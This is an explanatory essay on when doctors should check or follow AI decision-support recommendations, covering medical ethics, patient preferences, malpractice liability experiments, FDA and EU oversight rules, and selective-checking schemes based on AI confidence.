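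A decision support tool may serve a reasonable goal that is not the patient's. A Michael Lewis book excerpt in Nautilus gives the example of antibiotics, which may be the safest treatment for one patient even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria that endanger everyone. A health service could sensibly adopt a tool that recommends fewer antibiotics for this reason. But a doctor who follows it without telling the patient may be exposing the patient to a small risk for the public's benefit that the patient's own interests do not justify.

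### What professional codes ask

The World Medical Association states in its International Code of Medical Ethics that a physician's primary duty is to promote the health and well-being of individual patients, although physicians also have a responsibility to the population. The American Medical Association asks physicians to regard responsibility to the patient as paramount while caring for that patient. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, tells them to make the care of patients their first concern.

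These rules protect patients from doctors who might put other interests first, such as an employer's or their own. But a doctor who relies on a tool and a doctor who checks it may both be trying to do the best for the same patient. Loyalty to the patient is a reason to override a recommendation that saves the hospital money at the patient's expense, but it doesn't help doctors judge whether their own estimate of kidney risk is better than the tool's.

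The international code's requirement that physicians exercise independent professional judgement gives more support to checking. A doctor who passes on whatever the software recommends hardly seems to be judging anything. But a doctor also exercises professional judgement by studying the evidence for a tool, confirming that it suits the patient and concluding that it is more accurate than they are. Doctors do much the same when they accept a pathologist's report without looking at the slide. Unlike software, though, the pathologist is a professional with a duty to the patient. Somebody therefore has to answer for the choice of tool, but that person need not recheck each result.

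Doctors also have a duty not to harm their patients, which ethicists call non-maleficence. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation and gives a dangerous drug has harmed the patient, however good the drug's record is. That seems a powerful reason to check. But overriding a correct recommendation can do just as much harm, and the harm may be harder to see, because when an untreated patient gets worse, the cause seems to be the disease rather than the doctor's decision.

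People tend to judge harm from treating differently from harm from not treating. Scientific American reports on a study whose participants showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when that carries the greater risk. A doctor with this bias, trying to avoid causing harm, would reject recommendations to treat too readily and give recommendations to wait too little scrutiny. Their patients could come to more harm as a result.

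Grove and Meehl see a double standard among clinicians who think it unethical to use a formula that nobody has tested on their own patients, yet make grave decisions every day by their own judgement without having counted how often it is right. They propose simply keeping records, since a few hundred cases would show how well either method works. If the duty not to harm requires evidence for a tool, it also requires some evidence that the doctor's overrides are safe.

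### Patients' values

A tool that recommends an action, rather than only estimating a risk, must rank the possible outcomes. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. The ranking put longer survival first, but a patient might care more about avoiding side effects. McDougall worries that doctors will treat the highest-ranked option as the best one, which would bring back paternalism with a computer in the doctor's place. She wants developers to build tools that rank treatments by the patient's own priorities.

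Suppose a tool estimates that 60% of patients like this one will survive five years with an aggressive treatment and 50% with a milder one, and recommends the aggressive treatment. The patient is a violinist, and the aggressive treatment often damages the nerves in the fingers. If she chooses the milder treatment, she and her doctor have overridden the recommendation without questioning either estimate.

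In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), a reply to McDougall, Ezio Di Nucci argues that she fails to separate evidence-based advice from the decision, which people still make, and that she overlooks how machine learning could make medicine more personal by drawing on large amounts of data. His distinction is sound, but it protects the violinist only if her doctor talks to her before acting on the advice. A busy doctor who starts the treatment at the top of the list without talking to her is treating the advice as the decision.

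In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) accept that doctors will have some obligation to bring their judgements into line with an AI that surpasses them. But they argue that an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. With such an AI, the doctor could tell the violinist that her chances are 60% and 50% but could not explain why.

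How much this matters depends on why the patient wants to know. The violinist can choose between her treatments with the two survival figures and a description of the side effects. A man with a high risk of kidney decline may want to know whether losing weight would help, and he can't learn that from the tool's estimate. He might not learn it from a list of the factors that most influenced the estimate either, because a factor can predict decline without causing it. His doctor would have to look for the answer in research on weight loss, which doesn't require understanding the software.

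Doctors therefore have a duty to discuss what a treatment is meant to achieve, because of patients' values, but those values are a much weaker reason to recheck the tool's facts. Knowing what a patient fears most doesn't give a doctor more knowledge of survival rates. Grove and Meehl draw a similar distinction in reply to the complaint that using statistics means treating people as objects. A doctor who chooses penicillin over another drug for a sore throat because it worked better on average in studies can still be kind and tactful with the patient.

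The facts and the aims are harder to separate when a tool reports only "start treatment", because the developers have combined an estimate of risk with a decision about how much risk justifies treatment. The patient might not agree with that decision. To separate the estimate from the decision, the doctor needs to know the estimate, the outcome it refers to and the threshold the developers set. Developers can state the outcome and threshold once for the whole tool, so the doctor doesn't have to work them out for each patient.

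Talking about aims can also uncover new facts. A patient who says she hates taking tablets may add that she stopped taking them a month ago, which isn't in the tool's data. A doctor who hadn't planned to check the recommendation would then have good reason to.

### One patient or a thousand

Doctors might also override recommendations because they think differently about one patient than about many. Don Redelmeier, a physician, and Amos Tversky, a psychologist, reported evidence of this difference in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups* (1990). According to the excerpt in Nautilus, they started from a puzzle about gambling. People usually refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, but most accept a hundred such bets. A doctor who sees the same illness repeatedly is in effect making the same bet many times, so Redelmeier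 wondered whether doctors would also choose differently when they thought about a single case.

The two researchers gave physicians imaginary cases that described either one patient or a group of patients with the same problem. Physicians who considered one patient were more likely to order an additional test and less likely to ask about organ donation. In another scenario, students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment for a blood condition when considering one woman than when considering many.

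Some readers took this as the familiar conflict between a patient's interests and society's. Redelmeier and Tversky replied that the physician's own judgments conflicted, since the groups consisted of the same kind of patient. A doctor who favours a treatment for each individual patient but opposes it as a general policy cannot be right both times. If this inconsistency were common, it would help explain why doctors depart from guidelines and AI recommendations, which come from people who think about groups.

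In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) could not reproduce the result for the blood condition. They gave the scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors and varied whether it concerned one patient or a group, whether the risks appeared as probabilities or as numbers of people, and how the possible answers were worded. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how strongly the jurors recommended treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, jurors who saw the new wording recommended treatment more often for the group, the reverse of the 1990 finding.

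In a 2006 experiment with a different task, 168 participants ranked nine vaccines and the option of no vaccine for an approaching flu epidemic, either for one patient or for 1,000. Of the participants, 69 were resident physicians or medical students and the rest were undergraduates. Without a vaccine, 60% of people would catch the flu. Each vaccine reduced that risk but sometimes caused a reaction twice as bad as the flu. Participants ranked "no vaccine" near the bottom for both one patient and 1,000, at about eighth out of ten on average.

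Whether people considered one patient or many explained roughly 0.3% of the variation in their answers in the flu experiment, compared with about 4% in the original blood-condition scenario from 1990. The corresponding values of f², the ratio of explained to unexplained variation, were 0.0026 and 0.045. The flu experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so it could have missed one. But its result and that of the much larger jury study together make such an effect unlikely.

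The undergraduates who had ranked the options for one patient tended to think that vaccination would look better if they were treating 1,000 patients, but the rankings did not show this difference.

The researchers suggest that people add up money but not health. Someone who wins five bets of $200 and loses five of $100 is $500 richer. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the total is a gain of 40 years, but no patient receives that total, and it doesn't help the five who lost two years. People who refuse to add up health may decide what is best for one patient and apply the same decision to everyone. The argument from each patient's chances doesn't require adding up health across patients either, so it may persuade doctors more than a statement about average benefit.

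The new experiments tested only risky treatments, so doctors may still order more tests for one patient than they would recommend for a group, or avoid awkward subjects such as organ donation. But Hux, Levinton and Naylor found in 1994 that physicians were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline, which is some evidence that doctors, too, do not generally decide differently for individuals and groups. Doctors who override AI probably have other reasons, such as distrust of the tool or confidence in their own judgement.

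Redelmeier and Tversky's logical point still holds despite the failed replications. A doctor who would follow a tool's recommendation for everyone with a certain set of facts needs some further fact about a particular patient to justify an exception.

### What patients want

Patients may share the belief that a machine will overlook what is special about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free test of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and about 27% when a computer would, although the researchers told them the two were similarly accurate. In further experiments, they traced the reluctance to a belief that AI cannot account for a person's unique characteristics. People who considered themselves more unusual than others were more reluctant.

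The reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. But these participants may have assumed that the doctor would think about the AI's advice. If a doctor adopts every recommendation without examining it, patients might still object because they feel that the computer made the decision.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) drew a more favourable conclusion from the same research, stated in the title of their commentary, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better than the human*. Longoni and her colleagues replied that resistance to AI is one of several considerations, and that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh it. On either view, patients care about both accuracy and who decides, so a doctor should not assume they would want a less accurate decision just because a human made it.

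Interviews give a better idea of what patients fear. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (2026), Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions about the planned prescribing tool that Cooper and colleagues also discussed with clinicians. A 71-year-old man worried that doctors would feel pressured to follow the algorithm and would fail to consider a patient's social, physical or psychological circumstances. A 76-year-old man asked whether the aim was to improve care or save money. Others liked the idea of a prompt that might remind a doctor about a patient's kidneys.

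Some of these patients already felt that doctors imposed decisions on them. One woman said that in most cases "it's them telling you". A doctor who carefully checks a tool's recommendation and then announces the result would not have helped her. Most participants wanted to take part in decisions, but some were happy to leave minor matters to the doctor. One man would do so for a rash but would want to consider all the implications of a knee replacement.

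The participants saw only a static picture of the tool, so they were describing what they expected rather than what they had experienced. They had also agreed to a second hour-long interview on the subject, which suggests they were more interested in it than most patients are.

An American focus group suggests that patients may care more about having a person to talk to than about who makes the diagnosis. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to rate their comfort with five uses of AI from 1 to 5. The average was 4.00 for a program that found a slipped disc that a radiologist had missed and then confirmed, and 3.94 for a system that recommended an HIV test, which the clinician then offered. It was only 1.68 for a computer-generated human who told a patient by video that they had diabetes, although a physician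 had made the diagnosis.

This group was small and unusually well educated, and in both diagnostic examples a clinician reviewed the AI's output. The patients' comfort may therefore have depended on that review. To find out, researchers could ask patients whether they would still want their doctor to check each recommendation if doctors who checked made more mistakes.

Some patients would probably want their doctor to check the AI's advice, and a doctor can respect that wish, just as the violinist's doctor respects her choice of the milder treatment. But patients can't make an informed choice without knowing how the doctor's checking is likely to help or harm them. The 15 clinicians interviewed for *Cautious optimism* (2026) considered openness about AI indispensable for informed consent, but worried that too much detail would overwhelm patients and reduce their confidence. For most patients,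 it may be enough to hear that the doctor is using a tool, how often it is right, and whether the doctor agrees with it.

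## Who answers for harm, and what the law asks of clinicians

A doctor who has told a patient about a tool may still have to defend the decision if the patient is harmed. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor had a duty of care, that the doctor failed to meet it, and that this failure caused an injury. Whether the doctor failed depends on the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

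Countries differ in who decides whether a doctor met the standard of care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American lay juries choose between experts hired by the two sides. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. In Britain, the Bolam test asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did.

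All of these standards concern whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it turned out to be right. A doctor can therefore defend following a recommendation that proved wrong, or overriding one that proved right.

### Four possible cases

| Case | Who is likely to be blamed | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, which was right | Usually nobody | Whether the doctor carried out the treatment competently |
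| Followed the AI, which was wrong | The doctor first, possibly also the hospital or developer | Whether a reasonable doctor would have accepted the recommendation |
| Overrode the AI, which was right | The doctor | Whether a reasonable doctor would have rejected the recommendation |
| Overrode the AI, which was wrong | Usually nobody, if the doctor's own choice was right | Whether the doctor carried out the treatment competently |

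Doctors get no legal credit for preventing harm by overriding a wrong recommendation, because an avoided injury doesn't lead to a lawsuit. But if they override a correct recommendation and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can point to a record of the advice they rejected. The developer is unlikely to be sued in that case, since its tool gave the correct answer.

The two role conceptions differ most in the second case. The German students who favoured relying on the tool thought a doctor should not answer for its error if good evidence supported its use, while those who favoured checking it thought the doctor should have caught the error. Some of the students Funer and colleagues interviewed also wanted public authorities or medical societies to assess the evidence before a tool reached the clinic. A doctor who relied on a tool approved by such a body could better justify trusting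 it.

There are still too few lawsuits over medical AI to show how courts treat them, so researchers have asked people to imagine being jurors.

### Following the AI or following usual practice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment, run in March 2020. It analysed answers from 1,356 American adults who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in all four versions the chosen dose harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

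Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely on medical experts. The table gives the average ratings. Higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision and so less risk of liability.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
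|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American participants scored doctors 1.22 points higher for following the AI than for overriding it, whether the doctors gave the standard or the non-standard dose. They scored doctors 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose than for giving the non-standard one, whether or not the doctors followed the AI. The participants therefore gave more weight to following the AI than to matching usual practice.

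Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans three years later, but following the AI raised ratings by only 0.42 points and matching usual practice by 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two studies may have had different kinds of participants. German adults gave somewhat more weight to usual practice than to the AI. The German physicians cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI, and any effect of usual practice on their ratings could be due to chance.

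Because the patient was injured, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor overrode it. Participants were therefore more forgiving of doctors who accepted bad advice than of doctors who rejected good advice. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally, so choosing standard care over unusual advice gave the doctor no extra protection. No group clearly favoured doctors who overrode the AI.

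Participants' ratings may differ from jury verdicts, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The participants also heard no competing experts, who might have argued about whether to trust such a tool. The German physicians worked at four university hospitals and may judge colleagues differently from court-appointed experts. Both studies used the same cancer case, so they don't show whether people would react similarly to a missed diagnosis.

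The law professor Sara Gerke concludes from the 2020 results that the safest use of AI for now is as a "confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment", as she told Medical Economics (2025). She added that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice even when it departs from usual care. A doctor who uses AI only for confirmation has little legal risk, but patients gain nothing when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.

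### Radiologists who disagree with AI

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two imaginary lawsuits over missed diagnoses, one involving a brain bleed that a radiologist had overlooked and the other an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

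The radiologist therefore lost much more support by disagreeing with a correct AI than they gained by agreeing with a wrong one. Bernstein suggests that people think AI gets everything right. In line with this, participants were more lenient when they learned about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

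In March 2026, the team published a follow-up in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always dismissed it. Some participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had examined it both before and after. In an early version of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had examined the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist had examined it twice.

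The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion independently, but the experiment cannot show which. It also did not test whether the extra reading improves accuracy. American doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

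### How the fear of blame affects decisions

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors would judge it. Suppose a doctor believes that following a recommendation has a 30% chance of harming the patient and overriding it has a 20% chance. Suppose also that, after harm, jurors would find against 50% of doctors who had followed the AI and 75% of those who had overridden it, roughly as in the brain-bleed study. If every injured patient sued, the doctor's chance of losing a case would be

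following: 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

overriding: 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%

The override would clearly be better for the patient but would not change the doctor's legal risk. With these figures, an override would lower that risk only if it cut the chance of harm by more than a third. A doctor worried about lawsuits might therefore follow advice they believe is slightly worse for the patient. Psychologists would not call this automation bias, because the doctor does not trust the advice.

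The legal pressure on radiologists depends on what the AI recommends. A radiologist who follows a false alarm will usually order another test, which rarely leads to a lawsuit, but one who dismisses a true alarm may face a jury. If the AI calls a scan normal, a worried radiologist can still order a test at little legal risk. Fear of blame would therefore encourage radiologists to accept the AI's alarms and doubt its all-clears. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this exposes patients to anxiety, unnecessary tests and higher costs.

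Accountability thus gives doctors a reason to look at each case, to show they used their own judgement, and then a reason to agree with the AI. In a patient's record, this would look like careful checking. But checking improves on the AI's advice only when doctors override it, and the threat of blame discourages them from doing so.

### The American condition of independent review

Regulators often assume that a clinician will check what software recommends. In the United States, a law of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

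1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

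The first condition excludes programs that read mammograms or ECGs, no matter how clear their explanations are. For other software, the fourth condition is often decisive. The FDA recommends that developers state who the tool is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients it may work badly for. The tool should also alert the doctor if any of the patient's data are missing or look wrong.

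Most of this describes the tool as a whole. The FDA adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the individual patient helps a doctor, but it accepts other ways of making independent review possible. It applies the same recommendations to complex and proprietary software, so a developer does not necessarily have to show every step of a calculation.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because a doctor would not have time to review its advice. The agency may choose not to enforce its rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but it may enforce them against one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. In its guidance, the FDA cites automation bias as a reason, since people under time pressure are more likely to accept a machine's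 suggestion.

But having enough time does not solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still did worse when their AI advice contained errors. Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch mistakes either. The exemption therefore depends on doctors being able to review recommendations, which they may be only partly able to do.

The condition concerns what the developer intends and provides, and does not oblige a doctor to review every recommendation. Software that fails it is still legal but becomes a device under FDA oversight. In effect, American law lets developers either give doctors the means to check the software or accept regulation of a product on which doctors may rely more heavily. The regulated route resembles the relying students' demand for official approval, although FDA authorisation is not always proof of benefit, as the kidney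 test shows.

The choice of route could still matter in court. If a doctor followed the software's advice without reviewing it, although the instructions said to, the patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor had misused the software.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. The category excludes simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

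The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system.

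These are abilities, and the article does not require a doctor to examine each recommendation before acting on it. A separate paragraph covers systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have each verified it. The legislators could have required a similar check of every result in medicine, but did not.

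A hospital could comply even if its doctors followed most recommendations, as long as they had a real opportunity to intervene. An override button would not be enough for a doctor who had neither the time nor the training to use it. Oversight can also cover many patients at once. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter describes the most basic form of oversight as the ability to overrule an algorithm, which includes adjusting its risk settings. A hospital does this when it changes the threshold of a sepsis alert after testing it on local patients.

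Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make the EU's medical device laws the main framework for these products.

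### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

A doctor who can override the AI is an obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for choices by developers and hospitals that they did not control. The term comes from the heat sink, a part that draws heat away from other components.

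Their white paper reports a British project funded by the MPS Foundation. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, set up the foundation. Experienced clinicians held mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. There were six possible arrangements, ranging from no AI to a system that had already talked to the patient, and each clinician had three consultations using arrangements from this set. The researchers controlled the supposed AI themselves.

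Clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. Asked who would be responsible, several clinicians answered only "Me". One diabetes doctor said they would not risk their medical registration for a model's statistics. Another said they felt bewildered after disagreeing with the AI and lost confidence for the rest of the consultation.

These clinicians may have overestimated their legal risk. Under the Bolam test, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. But a patient who cannot prove the doctor was negligent may also find it hard to win a claim against the developer. Lawton and colleagues explain that British product liability law comes from a 1985 European directive that is difficult to apply to AI. The EU reformed its rules after Britain left.

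Lawton and colleagues recommend that, until British law changes, AI tools should give doctors information such as risk figures but not recommend treatments. Most of the clinicians in their project preferred this arrangement, partly because a recommendation made complicated cases look too simple. It would also spare doctors having to explain why they rejected a recommendation. But risk figures can also be wrong, and a lawyer could still ask why a doctor ignored one. If a tool is better than doctors at choosing treatments, withholding its recommendations could protect doctors at their patients' expense. The project studied simulated consultations and did not measure patients' health.

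### Does responsibility keep doctors attentive?

Lawton and colleagues, with good reason, do not want to exempt clinicians from liability. Liability gives them a motive to notice that a blood sample came from the wrong person or that the patient looks much sicker than the score would lead them to expect. If nobody at the bedside were responsible, such errors might reach the patient more often.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether responsibility has this effect. They analysed the answers of 96 physicians who diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their diagnosis. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and AI developers shared it equally. A third group received reminders about responsibility when its members disagreed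 with the AI, and a control group received no such instructions.

Final accuracy was 60% with full responsibility and 59% in the control group, so telling doctors they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Accuracy was 50% with equal responsibility and 72% with the reminders. The low score with equal responsibility somewhat supports the worry that doctors take less care when they share the blame, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

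The reminders look promising, but Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right. The reminders may have helped doctors reject its mistakes or led more of them to accept its correct answers. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none risked a lawsuit or their licence. Real liability might make doctors more careful or more defensive than an on-screen reminder would.

Even an attentive doctor can detect only some kinds of error. Lawton and colleagues want the law to align liability with control, so that clinicians would share liability with the people who design, supply and install a system. A developer might then be liable for a defect in the model, and a hospital for failing to test it on local patients. A doctor who relied on the tool would still be liable for ignoring a penicillin allergy the patient had mentioned, but not for an error that no examination of the patient could have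 revealed.

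## Checking some recommendations, or none

Clinicians who check every recommendation spend most of that time on correct ones, and may replace some of these with mistakes. In selective checking, clinicians examine only the recommendations that meet a stated rule, and the rest take effect without review. Some researchers and investors want to go further and let AI do certain medical tasks without a physician.

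### Choosing which recommendations to check

A hospital first has to decide on a rule for selecting which cases to check. A clinician then examines the selected cases and accepts or overrides each recommendation. The hospital records every override and the reason for it, and later compares it with what happened to the patient. If the overrides are wrong more often than the recommendations they replaced, the hospital can change the rule or choose different people to do the checking.

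The simplest rule is to have a clinician check cases where the tool's own confidence is low. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes an AI for virtual urgent care that was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, although the researchers had chosen simple complaints. A hospital can also require a check for patients who differ from those in the training data, such as a teenager when the developers used only adults' records. Or it can require one when an error could do serious harm, and have a clinician confirm every recommendation to stop a blood thinner, however confident the tool is.

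Another rule selects cases in which the AI disagrees with the clinician's first opinion. Grand Challenge's *Vara* describes a German mammography program, also called Vara, that works this way. The program alerts the radiologist only after he or she has rated a mammogram as low in suspicion, and only if the program is very confident that the image is suspicious. This saves no reading time, because the radiologist still has to judge every image, but it limits second looks to a few cases.

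The disagreement rule works only if clinicians form their opinion before they see the AI's. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. Radiologists who adopt a wrong suggestion no longer disagree with it, so the rule would not select those cases.

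### How many to check

In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients. Suppose it also reports how confident it is. It is less than 60% confident about 50 patients and wrong about 25 of them. It is also wrong about 25 of the 100 patients for whom its confidence is between 60% and 80%, 25 of the 250 for whom it is between 80% and 95%, and 5 of the remaining 600. When clinicians examine cases, they correct 40% of the wrong recommendations but replace 4% of the right ones with mistakes. Each case takes six minutes.

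| Clinicians examine | Patients | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Confidence below 60% | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 71 |
| Confidence below 80% | 150 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| Confidence below 95% | 400 | 40 | 30 | 13 | 63 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 37 | 85 |

Checking removes nine errors in the first five hours, seven in the next ten, and only one in the next 25. In the last 60 hours, it adds 22 errors. A hospital would probably set the threshold at 80%, unless the extra error was likely to be serious or the clinicians had no more useful work to do in those 25 hours.

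The best threshold depends on how well clinicians can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of recommendations in a group that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong ones that clinicians correct, and *s* the share of right ones that they spoil. Checking the group reduces errors if *e* × *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means when

*e* > *s* / (*s* + *f*)

Given the figures above, checking helps only in groups of patients where the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time. For the Korean doctors who diagnosed ear diseases, the threshold would be about 13%. As tools improve, fewer groups will have error rates that high.

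These calculations assume that the clinicians perform equally well in every group. They may do worse on the patients the AI is unsure about, since cases that are difficult for the AI are often difficult for clinicians too. A hospital therefore needs to measure its clinicians' performance on the cases the rule selects.

### Learning from past cases

Software can set the thresholds by comparing the AI's past performance with that of clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built such a system at Google, called CoDoC, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC uses past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known to learn at which scores the AI is more likely than the clinicians to be right. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's result or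 defers to the clinicians.

On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, who got a further opinion when they disagreed. It missed no more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI tools the team tried, so learning when to defer does not help every tool.

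The researchers used opinions that clinicians had given while reading every mammogram. Radiologists who saw only the third that were difficult for the AI might read them differently, for example because they expected more cancers. The MASAI trial has since tested, on real patients, a simpler rule under which the AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist read the mammogram.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

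Clinicians can also check selectively without a fixed rule if a cue shows them which recommendations need closer checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), whose earlier trial had misled physicians in Pakistan with planted errors, tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

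One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, marked with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's first trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half the loss, although that trial used an older model and different physicians.

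The result is promising because the cues require little effort from physicians, who do not need to understand how ChatGPT works. However, the trial gave both cues together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure produced the result. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to spot, because researchers wrote them on purpose. A real mistake by ChatGPT is more likely to be one that other language models also make. If all three raters made the same mistake, the physician would see a green light.

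### When the tool is confidently wrong

Any rule based on confidence fails when the tool reports high confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose the hospital in the example buys a new scanner, and the AI now gives wrong recommendations for another 40 patients, each with more than 95% confidence. Clinicians who examine only recommendations below 80% will see none of these errors. They will check the same number of cases and correct the same number of errors as before, so the hospital's records of overrides won't show the change.

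To notice the problem, the hospital would have to check some confident recommendations too. If clinicians examined a random 60 of the 600 patients in the top group, they could expect to find one AI error in every two such samples before the new scanner arrived, and four or five in each sample afterwards. Examining each sample would take six hours, plus the time to establish the true diagnoses. A random sample finds too few errors to protect most patients, but it can show that the rule has stopped working.

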